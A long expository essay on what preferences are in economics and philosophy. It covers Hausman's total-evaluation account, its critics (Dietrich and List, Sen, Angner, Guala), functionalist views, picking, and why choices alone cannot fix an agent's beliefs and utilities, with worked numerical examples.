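On Monday, Franz thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine works. Staying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and going has 8, so he goes. On Tuesday, a colleague tells him that an engineer has been in, so he raises his estimate to 90 per cent. Staying now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and going still has 8, so he stays.

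Only his belief has changed. He ranked the three outcomes the same way on both days, and on Monday he walked to Starbucks even though he would rather have had coffee in the office. The calculation is the same whether or not the colleague was right about the engineer.

On Hausman's reading, the ranking and the belief are two separate causes of what Franz does, and the colleague's remark changed only one of them. But here too, if Franz's preferences among a rich enough set of acts and gambles are consistent, a decision theorist can derive both his probabilities and his utilities from them. A defender of the behavioural view can then treat the numbers in the table as a summary of what Franz would choose.

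Hausman interprets two other theories in the same way. In multi-attribute utility theory, an agent values a flat, for example, by valuing its size, rent and location. In game theory, players form preferences among strategies from their preferences among the game's outcomes and their beliefs about the game. Decancq finds these readings fresh, but worries that they still leave unexplained where the distal preferences, from which the others are derived, come from. Mainstream economists typically reply, in effect, that explaining this isn't their job. Hausman thinks this view is too narrow, though he doesn't expect anyone to produce a general theory of how preferences form.

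### Four errors in mindless economics

Dietrich and List argue that preferences, as Hausman says economists use them, are not a convenient fiction. They start with Gul and Pesendorfer's case for an economics concerned only with choices, and find four errors in it.

The evidence available to a science can grow. Microscopes and particle accelerators have made many things observable that earlier scientists could only speculate about, and there is no reason why economists should always be limited to records of choices. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1955 that people's expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction are also evidence of their utility. Dietrich and List accept that an economist could stipulate that economics uses only choices, to distinguish it from psychology. They consider this ad hoc but coherent.

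Another error is to confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived.

Dietrich and List also reject the inference that what nobody can observe does not exist. Few people would accept that inference about electrons. Occam's razor, the principle that a theory should postulate no more things than necessary, doesn't favour the behavioural view here, because a theory can also postulate too few.

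The last error is what Dietrich and List call the maximisation dogma. Gul and Pesendorfer want economic theories to represent people as maximising some function. Dietrich and List see no reason to insist on this before looking at the evidence, just as Kant had no good reason to insist that space must be Euclidean. Herbert Simon proposed that people often settle for an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that they use quick rules of thumb. These theories may turn out to be wrong, but they shouldn't be ruled out in advance for not representing people as maximisers.

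The point about content bears most on what preferences are, because Gul and Pesendorfer's argument depends on equating a theory's content with its testable implications for choice. The point about unobservable things may be somewhat unfair to them, since they could hold that preferences are irrelevant to economics without denying that preferences exist. The point about maximisation counts against Hausman as much as against Gul and Pesendorfer if he means choice determination literally, because people who settle for good enough do not always choose what they rank highest. Hausman grants this, which is one reason he calls choice determination an idealisation.

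Dietrich and List also argue for mentalism directly, since removing bad reasons for the behavioural view doesn't establish that mentalism is true. The best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs, such as a ranking or a probability function. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that the things their best theories require are real, unless they have independent reason to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, so economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real, just as physicists accept that quarks are.

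The conclusion follows from the premises, but it may not be enough to establish mentalism. Physicists' theories also assign every solid body a centre of mass, which is real in a sense but consists only in how the body's matter is arranged. A defender of the behavioural view could say that preferences are real in the same way, as facts about how a person's choices are arranged. In reply to a similar objection, Dietrich and List say that preferences play the role of motivating action, and that this is at least a sign of a mental state. But a ranking can motivate no one and still appear in an equation that implies choices, so they need a premise about causes to show that preferences motivate action.

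Dietrich and List concede that the dispute may be purely metaphysical in the simplest case, where an agent chooses with perfect consistency and without risk, and exactly one ranking fits her choices. It starts to matter in practice when several explanations fit the same choices but attribute different processes to the agent. They borrow Peter Wakker's distinction between models that only get the behaviour right and models that also get the process right. Wakker thinks the first kind is good enough for predicting a fixed and limited range of choices. The second kind is more likely to keep working when economists study situations they had not foreseen.

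### Acting against one's preferences

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, had criticised the behavioural view since the 1970s, but he doesn't think that a single ranking of any kind can do what economists want. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argues that the view makes everyone an egoist by definition. Because it defines preference by choice and utility by preference, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise her own utility, even if she is an extreme altruist. Sen recalls that economists are not alone in trying to learn about attitudes by asking about choices. In an English literature exam at Calcutta University, he was asked to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom he would choose.

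Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, had already criticised the approach for presuming too little, because choices are not the only source of information about people's preferences and welfare, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. As Lehtinen summarises Sen's complaint, economists give each person one ranking and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, express her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does, although a person who couldn't distinguish these would be somewhat foolish.

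Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is torturing prisoners makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If knowing this does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. People who act from sympathy may be helping themselves, since they share in the relief they bring about. Commitment, according to Sen, can lead people to act against their preferences.

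Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in whether the person benefits. A campaigner against torture may feel much better once it stops and still have acted from commitment, as long as she acted because torture is wrong and not because she preferred the result.

Hausman agrees that people care about more than their own welfare, and that economists should not confuse welfare with preference. But he thinks commitments influence preferences instead of competing with them. Sen's claim is harder for him to accommodate when it concerns rules instead of goals. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) holds that people can follow rules that take them beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even if those goals include the good of others.

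Sen describes a plane passenger who lowers his window shade so that his neighbour can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks the passenger does something he does not prefer, out of courtesy. Hausman replies that it only looks that way to an observer who has misidentified the options. If the passenger accepts norms of courtesy that rule out leaving the shade up, he most prefers to lower it, given those norms.

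Lehtinen finds this unpersuasive. The passenger knows what his options are, and it seems implausible that he preferred to lower the shade. Sen and Hausman agree about everything that moved him and disagree only about what to call it, so Hausman's description will appeal mainly to people who already accept that preferences are total.

Hausman's better argument is that economists need preferences to be total to predict anything. For example, two strangers play a game in which each decides whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the winnings of one player, Dana.

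| Dana's decision | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $4 | $1 |

Dana gets a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If she cares only about getting more money, game theory predicts that she will defect. In experiments with games like this, many people cooperate. If we said that they act against their preferences out of commitment, the theory would no longer predict what anyone does from what they prefer and believe. Lehtinen quotes Hausman's question: "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?"

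Hausman says instead that the table lists money, not preferences. Suppose Dana values each dollar at 1 but counts cheating someone who has cooperated as a loss of 2. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her, which is less than the 3 she gets if both cooperate. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player will cooperate, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and defecting has 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so she prefers to cooperate and does.

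Lehtinen agrees that the numbers in a game should include everything that motivates the players. But he points out that even then, preferences and beliefs alone don't determine choices in game theory. Theorists also need a solution concept, a rule for working out how the players will play. Commitment could perhaps be part of that rule, and would then help determine choices without being a preference or a belief. He admits it would be very hard to say exactly what such a rule requires and when it applies.

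Hausman's answer requires giving up the ordinary meaning of "preference". In everyday speech, a person can keep a promise although she would prefer not to, and her preference is one consideration among several. If preferences are total, nobody who knows her options can choose against them. Hausman presents this as a choice by economists about how to model behaviour, not as a discovery about people. He says the choice serves many of their purposes but is a very poor one for anyone who wants to understand how people deliberate.

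The same answer also makes preferences more changeable. Behavioural economists have found that people's choices depend on things like whether an outcome is described as a loss. Decancq writes that economists can respond by saying either that the description affects people's preferences or that it affects their choices in some other way. Hausman prefers the first response, so he needs a richer theory of how preferences form. He also has to hope that preferences are stable enough in the cases economists care about.

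Weakness of will, or akrasia, is harder to deal with. A weak-willed person does one thing while judging that another would be better. Suppose a smoker thinks that, all things considered, she would do better not to have another cigarette, but lights one anyway. If her preference is her judgement, she has chosen against it, and choice determination is false. If her preference also includes her craving, then she most prefers the cigarette at that moment, and choice determination still holds. But her evaluation is then no longer her judgement of what is best, and for this choice it is the same as that of a contented smoker who thinks the cigarette is well worth having.

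The two smokers are likely to behave differently at other times. The reluctant one may leave her cigarettes at home or ask a friend to hide them. She prefers to have fewer options, which violates Kreps's condition that a set of options is never worse than a smaller set it contains. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves published a theory of temptation in 2001 that starts from such choices. An economist can add to the smoker's ranking that she prefers an evening with no cigarettes in the house. But the obvious explanation for this preference is that she expects her craving to override her judgement, and a total ranking has already combined the two.

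Lehtinen notes that Hausman openly leaves akrasia and self-governance out of his account. Economists mostly want to know what happens when many people make choices, so they may not need to know much about each person's inner struggles. But Lehtinen says it is hard to tell in advance whether a given choice is close enough to a typical problem in economics for the account to apply. Smoking, for example, can involve akrasia, yet it interests economists a great deal.

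### How much the account asks of the mind

A total ranking of twenty options covers 190 pairs, and the options in each pair may differ in many ways that matter to the agent. Hausman claimed in his book that the only plausible way to arrive at a complete and transitive ranking is to adjudicate among competing considerations. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, took this to commit economists to a psychological theory in which people build their preferences by weighing many partial evaluations, such as those of price or taste.

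Angner thinks this theory is false and that economists don't hold it. He argues that cognitive science, supported by evolutionary considerations, has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that preferences are such demanding evaluations. Economists' own models of how preferences form and change also don't describe people as combining large numbers of partial evaluations. And the economists who shaped the discipline after the Second World War treated preferences as a starting point and refused to explain where they come from or how they relate to anything subjective.

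In his 2024 reply, Hausman accepts that some of what he wrote invited this reading, but says he never meant it. A total ranking is the opposite of a partial one, such as Jill's ranking of foods by taste alone. It doesn't have to be careful or well informed. Parts of it might rest on a whim, and she might abandon it after a minute's thought. Hausman still believes that a person could reach a complete and transitive ranking of everything only by an extraordinary feat of judgement, or perhaps with "a remarkably finely tuned gut". But he concludes from this that nobody has such a ranking. Economists therefore don't need a theory of how people form one.

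This answers most of Angner's charges except the historical one, which Hausman concedes is true of some important economists, including Samuelson. He thinks they were wrong about their own subject, because they could not have used preferences as they did without treating them as subjective.

In his reply, Hausman says that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choices, and that it implies nothing about where the rankings come from or how rational they are. This is much weaker than the idea that preferences resemble judgements, since a ranking that came entirely from habit could satisfy it. The account still differs from the behavioural view, in which preferences summarise choices and so can't influence them, but calling a preference an evaluation now adds little to calling it a cause of choice.

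This reply doesn't address Angner's more general objection, which is that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition at all. Geometers can prove theorems from axioms about points and lines without saying what a point is, and different things may satisfy the same axioms. Angner thinks Hausman has articulated "a useful model of the theory", presumably meaning one interpretation on which the theory is true, rather than discovered what preferences are.

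Hausman agrees that the axioms do not define preference, but he thinks that economists who say no more about what it is tend to confuse preferences with choices or with welfare. If they recognised that preferences are total evaluations, they would also see that they have to say something about how preferences among acts arise, even if only that people form them from their beliefs and their preferences among consequences. Otherwise they could explain why Franz went to Starbucks only by saying that he preferred going there to staying in the office. This is a good reason for economists to be clear about what they are assuming, but it doesn't show that only one kind of state could fit the assumptions. Angner could accept Hausman's whole argument and still call his account a model.

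## The view that preference is whatever plays a certain role in producing choice

If Angner is right that different things could satisfy economists' assumptions about preference, then preferences might be one kind of thing in people and another in firms or animals. Francesco Guala develops this idea by treating preferences as dispositions, and functionalists do so by treating them as whatever plays a certain causal role. On both views, something in the agent produces its choices, but the theory of choice need not include an account of what that is.

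### One disposition, many causes

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, compares preferences to the solubility of salt. As he defines it, an agent has a disposition when its causal properties make it behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Someone can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing anything about ions. Naming a disposition doesn't explain the process behind it, as when Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But naming the disposition is useful when several processes have the same result.

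For example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned at the thought of it. The second time, he felt nothing, but he remembered the food poisoning and decided not to eat the pizza. By the third time, he refused it out of habit, without thinking. Guala says Tony had the same preference each time.

Guala calls Tony's preference against pepperoni a "belief-dependent disposition", a phrase he takes from Hausman. Tony would presumably eat a slice if the waiter convinced him it was something else. Guala rejects the behavioural view because the circumstances that trigger a choice include beliefs, which nobody can observe.

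He also rejects mentalism, though all three of Tony's refusals had psychological causes. His main argument compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The table shows, from best to worst, the buyer's rankings of three cars on three criteria and the three committee members' rankings of three candidates.

| Criterion | Car buyer | Committee member | Hiring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
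| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

A buyer compares cars two at a time to save effort and takes the one that wins on more criteria. She therefore prefers car X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A committee has to vote on candidates two at a time, and it prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith, each by two votes to one.

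The two cycles have the same form but different causes. The buyer's comes from a mental shortcut, so presenting the cars differently might remove it. The committee members' rankings are also psychological, but each is transitive, and they produce a cycle only when the voting rule combines them, so only a different rule would help.

A single preference could have even more varied causes. Suppose that four agents each prefer a dry place to a damp one.

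| Agent | Why it takes the dry place | When it would take the damp one |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant choosing a flat | She remembers living with mould | The dry flat costs $200 a month more |
| A museum committee choosing a storeroom | One member wants to protect the paintings, another wants cheaper insurance, and they outvote the third | The dry room costs so much that one of them changes sides |
| A cat choosing where to sleep | It dislikes having wet fur | A dog is lying next to the dry spot |
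| A robot lawnmower choosing where to park | Its program counts damp ground as 5 metres further away than it is | The dry ground is more than 5 metres further away |

All four take the dry place if they register that a dry and a damp one are both available, and give it up if the drawbacks are large enough. They can all end up somewhere damp because of bad information, such as a false survey or a broken moisture sensor. But they have little else in common, and what would change the tenant's preference would not affect the lawnmower's.

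Guala uses this sensitivity to costs to argue that animals have genuine preferences. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for instance, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. By the same standard, a cocaine habit that no price could affect would not be a preference, though Guala notes that even addicts are rarely so unresponsive.

Guala thinks that behavioural economists already treat preferences as dispositions. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Kahneman and Tversky added a psychological account of how people simplify their options before comparing them, which explains why people's preferences follow this pattern. The preferences in turn explain people's choices. Guala thinks other agents' preferences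 need other explanations: "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

### Where the role comes from

Functionalists agree with Guala that many different mechanisms can produce the same preference, but they conclude that preferences are mental states. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can change the belief in our explanation and predict that the cat will go there instead. A description of the cat's neurons would be harder to adjust. For a functionalist, a state that combines with the cat's beliefs in this way is a desire, whatever it consists of.

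Guala thinks his disagreement with functionalists is partly about the word "mental", but also that their definition misses what economists have been arguing about. Functionalism began as a way to study the mind without looking at its underlying mechanisms, which are what behavioural economists want their colleagues to examine. Calling preferences mental states in the functionalist sense would therefore not settle the economists' dispute.

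Functionalists also have to say what role preferences play, and one source for this is everyday psychology. In a passage that Thoma quotes, David Lewis described decision theory as setting out the consequences of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice". Preferences would then have to do most of what desires ordinarily do, beyond guiding choices. In Clarke's example, Eve's liking for Aerosmith might also make her smile when she hears them and feel disappointed when she gambles on hearing them and loses. It might have grown stronger if she had spent time with other fans.

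Clarke objects that everyday psychology doesn't settle which of these effects are essential. The same problem arises for beliefs. Some people would say that a person can't really believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism unless a doctor's testimony could affect her view, and others would disagree. Thoma points out that ordinary desires are also less fine-grained than the preferences of decision theory.

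Beck avoids both problems by taking the role from economic theory, much as some functionalists take the roles of other mental states from scientific psychology. A preference is then whatever helps produce the full set of choices that the economist's utility function and probabilities imply. It can be as fine-grained as the theory requires, and it doesn't have to cause reactions such as smiling.

Beck argues that this still says something about what happens inside the agent. Suppose an economist observes Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without important meetings, and gives her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarizes her observed choices well, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it rules out the mechanism that would make her choose tea before a meeting. But Thoma's patterns include what she would choose on days with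 important meetings, and the function is wrong about those choices too. The example therefore counts against identifying preferences with actual choices, but not against Thoma's version of the behavioural view.

### How functionalism might collapse

Clarke argues that functionalism collapses into claims about inputs and outputs. This argument especially threatens Beck's view because Beck gives preferences such a thin role. Clarke starts with two-step functionalist hypotheses. One such hypothesis might be that if Eve had certain friends and a certain menu, her utilities would be 100 for Aerosmith and 80 for Beyoncé, and that with those utilities she would choose Aerosmith. It would include similar claims about every other combination of friends and menus.

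If any collection of brain states can count as a utility, such a hypothesis only lists what Eve would choose in each situation, because one can always group and label her brain states to fit. Clarke thinks the same reasoning applies to at least some hypotheses with more steps.

### Two machines that choose like Eve

Suppose an engineer builds two machines to choose music for Eve. The first, a calculator, stores her utilities, 100 and 80, and her 25 per cent probability that the top card is a diamond, and works out the expected utility of each option on the menu. The second, a list machine, stores the 15 menus possible from her four options, with the right choice written next to each. Both machines make the same choice from every menu.

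The comparison resembles a well-known argument about intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), held that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, but differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He described a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but isn't intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, not its inner processes.

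We can distinguish Eve's two machines by how they respond to new situations. Suppose both are told that 70 of the 100 cards in the deck are diamonds. The calculator changes the probability of a diamond from 0.25 to 0.7. The gamble that gives Beyoncé for a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise is now worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86, and the reverse gamble is worth 94, so the calculator switches to the reverse gamble when Aerosmith for certain is not available. The list machine cannot use the new information, so its choices stay the same.

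The engineer could give the list machine a separate page for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. It would then have 1,515 entries and pass this test. More pages could cover changes in Eve's tastes. For any set of tests specified in advance, some list passes them all, so no finite record of choices can strictly rule out a list.

But lists soon become impossibly long. Each new option doubles the number of menus, and 300 options make more menus than there are atoms in the observable universe. An earlier paper by the same author as the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argued that no machine could memorise enough answers to pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse like a person. Similarly, if a machine keeps choosing consistently from menus that nobody could have foreseen, it almost certainly isn't using a list, though it might still be following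 rules of thumb instead of weighing outcomes.

A list long enough to match the calculator in every case is therefore only a thought experiment, but it shows clearly how the positions differ. On the behavioural view, the list machine would have exactly the calculator's preferences. Guala would presumably agree, and leave engineers to explain how those preferences arise. He could not say this about the 15-entry version, which ignores information about the deck.

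On Hausman's account, the list machine seems to have no preferences. An observer could work out a ranking from its entries, but the ranking wouldn't cause any of its choices, because each entry determines the choice from only one menu. Functionalists who rely on everyday psychology would probably agree, since the machine is never pleased or disappointed. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists define mental states partly by their relations to one another, so behaviourists would attribute mental states to some possible organisms that functionalists would not. The list machine seems to be a similar case.

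Beck's version gives a less clear answer. The list machine produces every choice that the utility function implies, so it seems to have the preferences, unless its "utilities" are not genuine variables. Clarke considers several tests of what makes a variable genuine:

- It must be possible in principle for the variable to have a different value. The list machine passes. To make it favour Beyoncé, the engineer can rewrite the 11 entries for menus with more than one option.
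- All the states that make up the variable must be in the same area of the brain. The list machine fails the equivalent test, because Eve's liking for Aerosmith is spread across its entries. But functionalists who adopt this test are betting that brains store utilities locally, and they wanted to avoid claims of that kind.
- Other things must depend on the variable in a systematic way. Clarke thinks this adds almost nothing here, since the collections of brain states already satisfy it.

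One could also say that being genuine is a basic notion that nobody can define, but Clarke suspects most economists would find this too mysterious.

Even the mildest test, that utilities can take other values, implies that there is in principle some way to make a voter rank a centrist first, then a neo-Nazi, a free-market liberal, a Stalinist, a Green and a social democrat. Clarke doubts that anyone is so malleable. The test suits the list machine better than it suits people, because the engineer can write any order into the machine.

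Functionalists may have a better option. In the calculator, raising Beyoncé's number from 80 to 120 changes the choice from all 11 menus at once, whereas in the list machine each entry has to be changed separately. A functionalist could count something as a preference only if changing it changes many choices together. This requirement concerns how the agent is organised, not where its parts are or what they are made of. People might turn out not to be organised this way, and Clarke might object for that reason. But someone who says that people weigh outcomes, and don't merely choose as if they did, should be willing to accept that risk.

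### Mentalism about agents that are not human

In his 2024 reply to critics, Hausman calls Guala's argument compelling. He accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, and that these have different causes from human preferences. His own view is therefore "only a view of human preferences", and he concedes that it is less general than the view that preferences are choices.

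This concession may weaken Hausman's case about people too. He argued that preferences must be total comparative evaluations because economists combine them with beliefs to predict choices. But economists also do this with households. Guala describes a family in which Vince prefers the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, so they follow a rule of spending half of each holiday in each place. The family has stable preferences that neither of them shares. If the theory works for the family without any family evaluation behind its choices, then showing that Vince evaluates anything takes evidence about him beyond the theory's success in his case.

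Hausman could repeat his answer to Angner, that an evaluation is only a ranking that influences choices. But that may concede too much, since some agents without human minds have such rankings. Functionalists can go further, as Christian List and Philip Pettit have by extending mentalism to corporate agents. Guala objects that this would require a single science of the mental that could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, and he thinks such a science is unlikely. It is not obvious why functionalists need one, though, since they hold that very different mechanisms can play the same role.

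A nonhuman agent that has preferences in Guala's sense may or may not evaluate its options. To find out, one has to examine how it chooses, and the answer may not depend on whether it is a living thing, a machine or a group of people. The robot lawnmower scores the places where it could park and goes to the one with the best score, so it has a ranking that influences its choices. The hiring committee has no consistent ranking of the candidates, even though all its members evaluate them.

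## Whether choices reveal preferences without knowledge of beliefs and reasons

An observer usually has to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. But an observer who doesn't know what the agent believed or why it chose as it did may learn very little from a choice, and sometimes there is no preference to infer.

### Picking

Ullmann-Margalit (1985) imagines you being offered a bowl of sweets that all look the same to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. If you take a sweet, you prefer it to going without, but not to the sweet next to it. People offered identical sweets have no trouble taking one, although Leibniz held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", on the grounds that a choice needs a reason.

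In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used the word "picking" for taking one option when no difference in a person's preferences determines which one she takes. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that they used "choosing" only when such a difference does determine it. Economists use "choosing" more broadly, so for them picking is one kind of choice. According to *The Concept of Picking*, someone who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. For example, a shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of soup might take whichever one her eye lands on.

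One such choice can't show whether the shopper preferred her tin or was indifferent, but further choices could. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a small sum of money to one option. If a cent off the next tin would make the shopper take it instead, she preferred the first very slightly, if at all. A defender of the behavioural view can therefore say that indifference, like preference, is a pattern in what people would choose.

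People also pick when they cannot compare their options, and then the test may fail. Sen discussed this in 1973 using Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two haystacks. If the ass was indifferent, it would have lost nothing by eating from either. The problem is more serious if it could not rank them. If it had then eaten from the left haystack, an observer would have concluded that it thought the left at least as good as the right, even though it had not reached that view.

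Suppose someone cannot say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids or the giant panda, and has $1,000 to give to a fund for one or the other. On Monday a sponsor offers to add $10 if she gives to the pyramids, but she gives to the pandas. On Tuesday she has another $1,000 and no sponsor, and she gives to the pyramids. She would certainly rather the pyramids got $1,010 than $1,000. If each gift shows that she thought the fund she chose was at least as good as the other, then she ranks the pyramids without the $10 at least as high as the pandas, and the pandas at least as high as the pyramids with the $10. Together, these rankings contradict the one preference she is sure of. But her preferences aren't circular, because she has no preference between the pandas and the pyramids and just picked one each time.

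Someone tasting coffee could produce the same pattern for another reason. Suppose that a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered cups from the row of 1,000, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, and notices only differences of 600 grains or more. She would take either of cups 1 and 500, and either of cups 500 and 1,000, but would always take cup 1 over cup 1,000. Unlike the donor, she cannot tell some of her options apart. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls choices like the donor's "Hard Cases", in which each option has reasons in its favour but those reasons do not settle the choice. To distinguish the donor from the drinker, an observer has to know something about their reasons, or at least about what they can perceive.

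### False beliefs about the options

An agent may also have a definite preference but make a choice that suggests a different one. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who inferred that she likes spoonfuls of wasabi would probably mispredict what she will eat next.

Guala gives an example in which two people make the same choice but have opposite preferences.

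| Diner | Prefers | Believes | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony | Pizza Vesuvio | Pizza Vesuvio is closed tonight | Pizza Bella Napoli |
| Vincent | Pizza Bella Napoli | Both restaurants are open | Pizza Bella Napoli |

If they learned on the way that Pizza Vesuvio was open, Tony would change direction and Vincent would not.

This problem didn't arise in the theory of demand, because the theory assumes that buyers know what they are buying. Anna's and Ben's receipts are evidence of their preferences only if they both knew that the rice was rice and what it cost. Guala points out that Samuelson designed his approach for choices without risk, in which economists could take beliefs for granted.

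Economists can't do that in game theory, where each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks nobody else will contribute. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give anything even if everyone else did. Someone who saw only that neither of them paid could not tell what sort of game they were playing.

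Hausman concludes that one cannot infer preferences from choices without premises about beliefs. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, states the extreme version of this claim, that any choices are consistent with any preferences given the right beliefs. This is true, but the beliefs required may be very strange. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi every day for a year, we could still say that she hates it and mistakes it for avocado each time, but it is much more likely that she has come to like it. Repeated choices are therefore better evidence than single ones, but this is because people learn from experience, which is itself a premise about beliefs.

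Berneman thinks choices may fail to reveal preferences even when we know the chooser's beliefs. In his example, an investor wants larger returns and believes a soybean fund will earn more than a mutual fund with the same risk. She still ends up with the mutual fund, either by mistake or because an emotion takes over as she is about to buy. Berneman says her belief and preference were not "efficacious", and that a third element is needed to connect them to action.

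The example may not show as much as he suggests. If the investor clicked on the wrong fund, she had a false belief about what she was buying. If her broker mixed up the order, she never chose the mutual fund. If an emotion took over, Hausman would count it as part of her total ranking, though this has the same drawbacks as in the case of the reluctant smoker. Some mistakes are mere slips, such as a jerk of the hand, but these are unlikely to form a pattern.

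Berneman also considers the reply that the purchase shows what the investor really believed. Anyone who says this can no longer find out her beliefs before seeing what she chooses. That would be a serious problem, because an observer who needs her beliefs to interpret her choices would have to infer them from those same choices.

### One bet, two explanations

The difficulty is greater when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose Nora is going out for the evening and can have one of two free tickets. One gives her a taxi ride home if it rains, and the other gives her the same ride if it stays dry. She takes the rain ticket.

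She may think rain is more likely than not. Or she may expect a dry evening but care much more about having a taxi if it rains. In the table, having no ride has a utility of 0 whatever the weather.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Utility of the ride if it rains | 1 | 3 |
| Utility of the ride if it is dry | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the rain ticket | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |
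| Expected utility of the dry ticket | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 |

More bets of this kind won't help us choose between the explanations, because on both the rain ticket is worth one and a half times as much as the dry one. Suppose the rain ticket gives her only a 70 per cent chance of getting the ride if it rains. It is then worth 0.42 on the first explanation and 0.7 on the second, so on both she still prefers it to the dry ticket. If we cut the chance to 60 per cent, it is worth 0.36 or 0.6, and on both she switches to the dry ticket.

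This works for any number of situations and any acts. Take the probabilities p(s) and utilities u(a, s) in the expected utility formula. Choose any positive number k(s) for each situation s, and replace them with

p′(s) = k(s) × p(s) ÷ K

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) ÷ k(s).

Here K is the sum of k(s) × p(s) over all the situations, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, k(s) cancels out, leaving p(s) × u(a, s) ÷ K. The new expected utility of every act is therefore the old one divided by K. Since K is the same positive number for every act, the ranking of acts and the resulting choices stay the same. For Nora, setting k to 1/3 for rain and 1 for dry weather makes K equal to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and turns the first explanation into the second.

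Other factors give other explanations. Nora's choices are even consistent with her being 99 per cent sure of rain, as long as a taxi is worth 66 times as much to her in dry weather as in rain. We can rule that out only because of what we know about people and taxis. Anyone who tries to infer a machine's reward function (the score it is modelled as pursuing) from its actions faces a similar problem.

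Savage's theory derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences, but only by assuming that the utility of a prize does not depend on the situation in which the agent receives it. He tied this assumption to conditions on choice, one of which is that the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. We could test this condition by offering Nora an ice cream instead of a taxi. If she then took the dry ticket, the weather would have to affect how much she values at least one of the prizes, though we couldn't tell which.

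If she took the rain ticket for every prize we tried, she would satisfy Savage's condition. But the second explanation would still fit if everything were worth three times as much to her in the rain. That would be odd, but the same problem is more realistic when someone bets on whether she herself will be seriously ill next year. Illness might make almost any prize worth less to her, and her bets could then match those of someone who thought illness less likely and valued the prizes equally whether ill or well.

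To separate the two explanations, we need independent information about what Nora believes. Suppose a forecaster says the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and Nora adopts this figure. On the first explanation, she should now be indifferent between the tickets. On the second, the rain ticket is worth 1.5 and the dry one 0.5, so she should still take the rain ticket.

But this works only if we know she adopted the figure. If she becomes indifferent, perhaps she adopted it and values the ride equally in all weathers. Or perhaps the forecast only lowered her probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/4, and the ride is still worth three times as much to her if it rains. Evidence of the same strength would lower her probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5 on the first explanation and from 1/3 to 1/4 on the second.

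Asking Nora would be simpler. If she says she expects a dry evening but would hate to walk home in the rain, we have good reason to accept the second explanation.

Some philosophers have concluded that we have to identify a person's beliefs and preferences together, rather than the beliefs first and the preferences afterwards. The lecture slides *what are preferences* quote Donald Davidson's description of subjective values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory". But the arithmetic shows that Nora's choices don't determine even the combination of her beliefs and preferences, so this approach needs further constraints, such as that her beliefs be reasonable given her evidence.

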